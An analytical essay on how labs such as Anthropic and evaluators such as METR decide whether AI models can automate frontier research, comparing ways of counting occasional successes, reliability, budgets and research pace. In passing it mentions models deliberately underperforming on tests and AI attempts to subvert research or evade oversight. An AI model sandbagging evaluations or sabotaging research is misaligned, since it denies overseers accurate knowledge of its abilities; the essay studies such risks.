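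Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the four insights Mythos Preview found. They treated the result as a lower bound because they had time for only a limited number of experiments. They also warned that the problem might be especially easy to automate because it had a clear and fairly quick test of success.

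### METR's objections to the survey

METR examined the February report with access to some unpublished material, including the survey questions, and published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it.

One problem was that the most reassuring answer covered everything from 0 to 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each saw a 40 per cent chance of replacement would all have answered "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 per cent or letting people enter any number.

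The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the level of safeguards the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and its key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured them, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

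One of those five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

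METR considered the small sample a minor issue. Sixteen people are too few to reliably detect a minority view. Even if all sixteen had independently answered no, up to 17 per cent of the staff could have disagreed, at 95 per cent confidence.

METR was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in randomised trials with software developers. It was especially sceptical that employees could judge the most that elicitation could get from a model they had barely used. This is a serious weakness in a survey about what a better scaffold could achieve, because someone who has only tried the model once per task has little basis for guessing what fifty attempts and a good verifier would produce.

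METR also argued that the survey set too high a bar by asking about full replacement. Even if people still chose the direction, progress could become dramatically faster once AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results. A "no" to full replacement doesn't rule out that speedup. An unreliable model that can be retried cheaply fits METR's example well, because much of the work left to AI is easier to check than the choice of direction.

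METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the most important fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had. METR recommended that Anthropic also track more direct signs of acceleration, such as the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs.

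### Judging models without the old tests

By August 2026, Anthropic had published a new risk report, covering events up to 15 July, that raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low to low. Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report also disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not intend to release.

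The report included results from CoBench, Anthropic's test of how well models diagnose past faults. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 62.8 per cent for Model 2, 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that a model capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, so it treats a lower score as evidence that a model could not replace them.

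Whether a model meets that bar also depends on the number of attempts. A model well below it on one attempt could be close to it on several. If 62.8 per cent is Model 2's success rate for a single attempt, two attempts would include the right diagnosis 86 per cent of the time if every problem were equally hard. The real figure would be lower because problems differ in difficulty, and using the second attempt would require a way to tell which diagnosis was right.

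CoBench also leaves out problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so the test takes longer to saturate. This filter lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular, but the model still scored higher than Mythos 5.

Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index of ability, which Mowshowitz estimates at about a month of progress. He suggests that Anthropic may have built the model for internal work without giving it a broad range of other skills. If so, a general index would understate the model's usefulness for research.

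Mowshowitz agrees that Claude could not yet replace the entire research staff. But he notes that many engineers were starting to say AI could replace junior employees within several months, and the reported failures seemed to him no worse than he would expect from a junior employee. He also predicts that if a leading lab's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to disregard the result. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even then, because he thinks people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a result shouldn't count. A similar worry lay behind the 2024 dispute, although the specific accusation turned out to be wrong.

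Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. The company judged that the model was comparable to Mythos 5 in research ability and, again, not close to replacing the staff.

When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic no longer ran the old research tasks. Recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them, and Anthropic said the results were no longer a significant part of its decisions. It relied mainly on its employees' experience with the model, supported by CoBench, the general index and internal measures of the pace of research, many of which it keeps secret. None of these showed that AI had produced a sustained doubling of the pace, though Anthropic warned that its measures lag and could miss a very recent change.

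Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic says one possible explanation is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations within the same token budget. The concern about o3 was that one model could use more tokens than another. Here the models had equal budgets but may have used them differently.

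METR also assessed Mythos 5.1, relying mostly on information from Anthropic and running a few tests of its own over ten working days. The model did very well in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, although METR thought the model's training might have prepared it for such tasks. The model remained below expert level at open-ended research and at assessing conceptual arguments. METR concluded the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but would still speed up researchers noticeably. METR also suspected that the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview had been too high.

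METR's reasoning depends on how often research provides feedback that makes retries useful. It suspects that feedback in much of AI research is sparser and takes more resources to obtain than in typical tests, so researchers need foresight and must devise their own ways to check progress. Mythos 5.1 was strongest where it could get a clear score after every attempt.

In November, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold on much the same grounds. One day later, it judged that the threshold had been met, based on its expected pace of research.

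## Should an occasional success count as a capability?

Anthropic's two November verdicts differed because they answered different questions, and the choice of question matters even more when a model is unreliable. Suppose a model speeds up a kernel on 2 per cent of attempts, and a timer picks out the successes. An evaluator could decide whether the model has this ability in at least four ways:

- count any success that plausible effort can find
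- count only what the model does reliably in a single attempt
- count what the model, its scaffold and its verifier deliver together within a stated budget
- give task scores little weight and measure how fast research actually moves

The researchers named below mostly defend the reasoning behind one of these answers, but few of them turn that reasoning into a rule for automation thresholds.

Technical definitions of capability don't settle the matter. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a right answer exceeds a small limit, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as out of reach if the success rate is below about 2.3 per cent, the highest rate still plausible after 128 straight failures. The model that produces a faster kernel in 2 per cent of attempts is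 therefore capable under the first definition but not the second. Neither definition considers cost, although at $10 an attempt the lab would pay only about $500 on average for a faster kernel.

### Counting any success

The case for counting every success starts with the risk that tests will underestimate a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, while a failure proves little, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more training. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of memory bugs. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) called it a commonplace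 that tests set only a lower bound on capability.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add a practical reason. What a model can do only under good conditions today may soon be routine, and a best-case result gives people time to prepare. They asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it lost track of login details. Development and submission cost $25. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because others might soon submit such apps in bulk.

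The full experiment consisted of one run, which succeeded. An agent with a true success rate of 5 per cent could also have succeeded on its only attempt, so the result is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. The warning was still reasonable, because even at a 5 per cent success rate a spammer would pay about $500 in development costs for each accepted app.

If any success counts as a capability, almost any program can do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any text, including the fastest kernel in the world, yet hardly anyone would say it can write kernels.

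If only successes found with a plausible amount of effort count, UNIFORM no longer qualifies as capable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 10^500 attempts to produce a particular 100-token program. But the verdict then depends heavily on the limit, so anyone who counts occasional successes has to say how much effort is plausible. A limit also doesn't exclude lucky guesses when there are few possible answers, as in the AIME maths competition, so a fair test would compare the model with random search on the same budget.

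Counting any success toward an automation threshold is mainly a theoretical position. Barnett and Thiergart want safeguards to go beyond what a model has demonstrated, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success per dollar or pass@k alongside the best case.

### Why ruling out differs from ruling in

Fifty straight failures are strong evidence that a model, with the scaffold tested, succeeds on less than about 6 per cent of attempts. One success in fifty is much harder to interpret, because it is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any success rate from about 0.05 to 11 per cent. At $10 an attempt, a success could cost anything from about $90 to about $20,000 on average, so the lab knows that the model can do the task but not whether it is worth using for it.

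Barnett and Thiergart would reply that even the fifty failures don't show the upper limit of what the model can do, because the next scaffold might succeed. For misuse by outsiders, they accept that tests can work in principle if evaluators are better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous abilities. That condition is hard to meet because nobody knows what the best attackers can do. It is easier to meet for automated research, where the main user is the developer, whose evaluators can use the same scaffold and budget as its best research team. If the model still fails, that is good evidence about what the team could get from it now.

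This evidence goes out of date as scaffolds improve, so the developer has to repeat the test. It also depends on the model trying, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model could deliberately do badly in tests. Extra training might bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of good performance, but they have no such examples for work beyond human ability.

An early warning and a final decision can therefore reasonably use different statistics. A warning should rarely miss a real ability, so it makes sense to count the best of many attempts and accept some false alarms, which lead only to a closer look. For example, a developer could investigate whenever any of 200 attempts succeeds. That rule would catch the 2 per cent kernel model 98 per cent of the time. It would also flag a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate about 18 per cent of the time.

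A final decision that a model has crossed a threshold can require expensive security or a halt to development, and one lucky run is a poor reason for either. The developer needs an estimate of how often the model succeeds and what each success costs, or evidence that research has sped up. It should also fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise testers can get the result they want by repeating the test until the model succeeds or by stopping before it does.

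### Counting only reliable attempts

A company that replaces its researchers with a model has nobody left to catch the model's mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it must be. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues would not accept it as an autonomous system. Errors also add up over the many steps of a long project.

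Harding and Sharadin define a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it "tried", a notion they make precise for machine learning. They don't set a single standard of reliability, and they accept that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be cause for concern.

Current models succeed at least once on far more tasks than they complete every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats at least one success in three attempts as a sign of capability and three out of three as a sign of reliability. Scores are two to three times higher on the first measure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times, and different models led on the two measures. Kimi-K3 completed the most tasks at least once, 93.89 per cent, but only 17.60 per cent every time. Claude Opus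 5 completed the most every time, 47.53 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. They measure reliability separately from accuracy, which can produce odd results if someone reads one number without the other. Their measure of consistent outcomes on a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)²

The kernel model that fails 98 per cent of the time scores 0.92 because it fails so predictably, while a model that succeeds half the time scores zero. A threshold based on reliability would have to require a high success rate as well as consistency.

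A single-attempt requirement is ambiguous because nobody has fixed what an attempt includes. If the kernel agent writes and times fifty versions during one run and submits the fastest, its pass@1 is about 64 per cent. If a scaffold instead starts fifty runs that each write one version, pass@1 is 2 per cent, even though the kernels are the same and the bill is roughly the same.

Retries can also make the whole system reliable without human supervision. If the scaffold can start up to 228 runs and stops at the first success, it delivers a faster kernel 99 per cent of the time and uses about fifty runs on average.

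Someone who favours single attempts could point out that most research has no timer, and that failed runs can do damage even when a verifier rejects their results. These are reasons to demand reliability from the complete system, including its effects on everything around it, but they don't show that the model must succeed at the first try. Harding and Sharadin leave room for this view, since they suggest treating a model with a very complex scaffold as a new model.

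### Counting the whole system within a budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for judging a model together with its scaffold and budget. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, the researchers tested six models on five benchmarks. They allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual amount, and up to 999 submitted answers. Depending on the version of the test, the models learned after each submission either whether the answer was right or only that it had been saved. The researchers also used earlier results from two hacking tests.

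Larger budgets helped a great deal on some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and much less on others. Newer models usually gained more from them, so a test with a small fixed budget increasingly understates what the best models can do. Resubmitting answers helped on every benchmark. Splitting the budget among separate runs helped most on plain questions and least on tasks where the agent changes files or programs as it works, so best-of-n may not suit engineering as well as it suits exam questions.

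McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report performance over a range of budgets, state how the test worked, and compare models at equal budgets. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for agents that do science, because a system can look better just because it had a larger budget. In one comparison it discusses, one system cost nine times as much as the other, but the difference in what they discovered was negligible.

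These proposals are about reporting, and applying them to automation thresholds extends them. Clymer and colleagues come closer to a threshold with a budget. One of their two thresholds is crossed when AI agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They must use less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training, and have help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. The threshold would allow any number of retries within those limits.

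McFadyen and colleagues made only five runs per task in each version, and five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 per cent. The experiments also provided perfect feedback, whereas researchers seldom find out immediately whether an answer is right. A lab that wants to know what it could achieve would have to replace that feedback with its own verifier, which would make some errors.

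A drawback of using a budget is that a model can gain an ability without changing. If the price of a kernel attempt fell from $100 to $10, the model would then count as able to compete with an engineer who does the job for $1,200. Whoever sets the budget can also determine whether the model counts as capable.

However, the risk also changes when the price falls, because the lab then has good reason to use the model. A threshold that ignored price would not reflect this change. Choosing a budget requires judgement, but an evaluator who allows only one attempt has also chosen one, without defending the choice. If the developer publishes results for a wide range of budgets, readers can use the budget they consider appropriate. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets show what a rich organisation could achieve, while results at low budgets show what people with few resources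 could achieve.

### Measuring the pace of research

Even a well-chosen budget is useful only for tasks that somebody has turned into a test. The alternative is to observe the lab itself. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for doing so, and want companies and outside organisations to start tracking them:

| Kind of evidence | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
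| Surveys | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; the share of AI-generated work with defects; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company-wide figures | Number of researchers and the spread in their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

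None of these measures counts failed attempts, but several would reflect them. A lab that retries many times uses more compute to run models for its own staff. If checking is slow, researchers will log more hours reviewing AI-generated work. If the verifiers are poor, people will find more defects after review.

Any single metric can be misleading. Compute's share of a lab's spending would rise if retries were replacing human work, but also if the lab were wasting compute on hopeless retries. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If a lab spent more on running models internally while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell unusually fast, that would be better evidence that its retries were productive.

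Clymer and colleagues define another threshold by the value of AI in practice. A lab crosses it once giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The comparison includes both what the lab gains from retries and what it actually spends on them. OpenAI's median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of headcount for the best agents, which is close to half, but a survey about one's own team is weak evidence about the whole lab.

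The main objection is that such evidence arrives late. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so little time may be left to intervene when the numbers become worrying. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. They describe their thresholds as communication tools and don't want developers to wait until one is crossed before acting.

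Progress can also jump after a long period in which little seems to happen. Suppose people choose the research direction, which takes a fifth of the time on each project, and AI does everything else instantly. Projects can then run at most five times as fast. If AI takes over the remaining fifth, that limit disappears, although the share of automated work has risen only from 80 to 100 per cent.

A third problem is that the companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders should check some of the figures.

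Supporters of this approach can only partly answer the objection that it gives warning too late. The fourteen metrics include scores on research tasks because these can rise before the lab's work changes, but Chan and colleagues admit that predictions based on them are imprecise. A developer could also act on a forecast, as Anthropic did in November. In either case, the developer would again rely on task scores or judgement for early warning, and would use the pace of research mainly to confirm or correct that warning.

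### Three cases

The four approaches differ most clearly when the same success rate has very different consequences. The table applies them to the kernel, research ideas that take months to judge, and an agent that supervises a large training run alone.

| What counts | Kernel: 2% success, automatic check | Research idea: months to judge | Training run: failures waste scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|
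| Any success | Capable | Capable, but nobody knows for months | Capable after one good run |
| Reliable single attempts | Not capable | Not capable, and nor are most researchers | Capable only if failures are very rare |
| Whole system within a budget | Capable if the budget covers about fifty attempts | Capable only if the lab can afford many tests | Depends on the loss from each failure |
| Pace of research | Capable if faster kernels noticeably speed up research | Shows up long after the idea | Wasted chips slow the measured pace |

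Requiring a reliable first attempt gives the wrong answer for the kernel, because the lab can get faster kernels whenever it likes for less than an engineer costs. Measuring the pace of research could also miss this ability, because one faster kernel may make little difference to the whole lab.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of a model's research ideas work, and that testing each one takes three months and $100,000. A working idea then costs $5 million, 10,000 times as much as a faster kernel from a model with the same success rate. Testing fifty ideas at once would still take three months. If any success counted as a capability, the first one would come too late to give early warning.

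Requiring reliability doesn't suit research ideas either. Experts can be capable researchers even if only 10 per cent of their ideas work. It is more useful to compare the cost of a working idea from the model with the cost of one from the experts, after each has discarded the ideas that look weakest. With these numbers and equally good selection, a working idea costs $1 million from the experts and $5 million from the model. A lab could estimate the success rates sooner by having models judge or propose ideas for projects whose results are already known, provided those results were not in the models' training data.

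The training run is the strongest argument for demanding reliability. Suppose a failure wastes $5 million of compute on average. A human team charges $100,000 to supervise the run and fails 2 per cent of the time, so its expected cost is $200,000. An agent uses $5,000 of tokens but fails 10 per cent of the time, so its expected cost is $505,000. The agent would have to fail less than about 4 per cent of the time to be cheaper than the human team, and one successful run is almost no evidence that it does.

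But the required reliability depends on the system around the agent. If the lab saves the state of the run often and an automatic alarm stops it when needed, a failure might waste only $200,000. The agent's expected cost then falls to $25,000 and the human team's to $104,000, so the agent becomes the cheaper choice by a wide margin even though its reliability hasn't changed. Judging the whole system accounts for this change, as it does for the value of the timer in the kernel case. This is the most useful of the four approaches where a lab can measure costs and failures, but judging research ideas also requires evidence from the lab's actual results.

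### An example of a reporting rule

A developer could apply the budget approach by publishing the same set of facts for every research task it uses in a decision. The following rule is only an illustration, which combines recommendations from McFadyen and colleagues, Kapoor and colleagues and *Autonomous Research Agents* with a report on the verifier's errors. The kernel figures are invented.

| What the developer reports | Example for the kernel task |
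|---|---|
| Number of attempts, fixed in advance, and what each includes | 500 fresh runs of up to 30 minutes, with 10 real successes |
| Full cost of an attempt | $10, including its share of checking |
| Selection method | Correctness tests and a timer, after which an engineer reads the kernels that pass |
| False acceptance rate before the engineer's check | 2 of 490 failures, or 0.4% |
| Human comparison | Engineers with the same code, machine, timer and budget |
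| Results over a range of budgets | Chance of success from $100 to $2,400 |

The engineer can estimate the false acceptance rate by reading only the accepted kernels, provided the tests have rejected no good ones. In this example, the tests and timer accept 12 kernels, and the engineer finds that 2 of them are wrong. The engineer can count the other 488 as failures without reading them.

The developer then reports how the chance of at least one verified success grows with spending. The human figures assume that one engineer's day costs $1,200 and that the $2,400 budget pays for two engineers working separately:

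| Total budget | Model's attempts | Model succeeds | Engineers succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | 18% | 0% |
| $500 | 50 | 64% | 15% |
| $1,200 | 120 | 91% | 50% |
| $2,400 | 240 | 99% | 75% |

A developer that reported one number could truthfully choose 2 per cent, for a single attempt, or 99 per cent, for the largest budget. The full table shows that the model beats the engineers at every budget from $100 up, which matters more for a decision about automation than either number alone. The developer should also give the number of successes on each task, not just an average.

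A developer that wanted its model to look weak could still easily game the rule. It could test with a poor scaffold while its researchers used a better one, or end the table just below the budget at which the model overtakes people. It could price attempts at what outside customers pay, when its own costs are lower. It could pick unusually hard tasks, or compare the model with its best engineer. A developer that wanted to advertise its model could do the reverse. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a company could similarly improve its reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures.

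Some of these tricks are harder if an outside evaluator chooses the tasks after the developer has settled on a scaffold, and if the developer must use the best scaffold its research teams have. Kapoor and colleagues also recommend publishing the agents' logs and recording every human intervention, so that others can check what counted as the model's own work. If a developer refuses to publish logs of real research because competitors would read them, an outside evaluator could inspect them in confidence.

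Cost is the more serious objection. The 500 kernel attempts cost $5,000 in total, which any large developer can afford. But Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000. Repeating that single task 500 times would cost $10 million. Fair human comparisons are expensive too. At $1,200 a day, one engineer costs about $24,000 a month, and a fair comparison needs more than one. Developers in a hurry to release a model would object to the delay, and nonprofit evaluators could not afford the tests without help.

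A cheaper version could require hundreds of attempts only on short tasks and accept a few on long ones, as long as the developer states how uncertain the results are. The evidence would then be weakest for projects lasting weeks, which most resemble a researcher's job.
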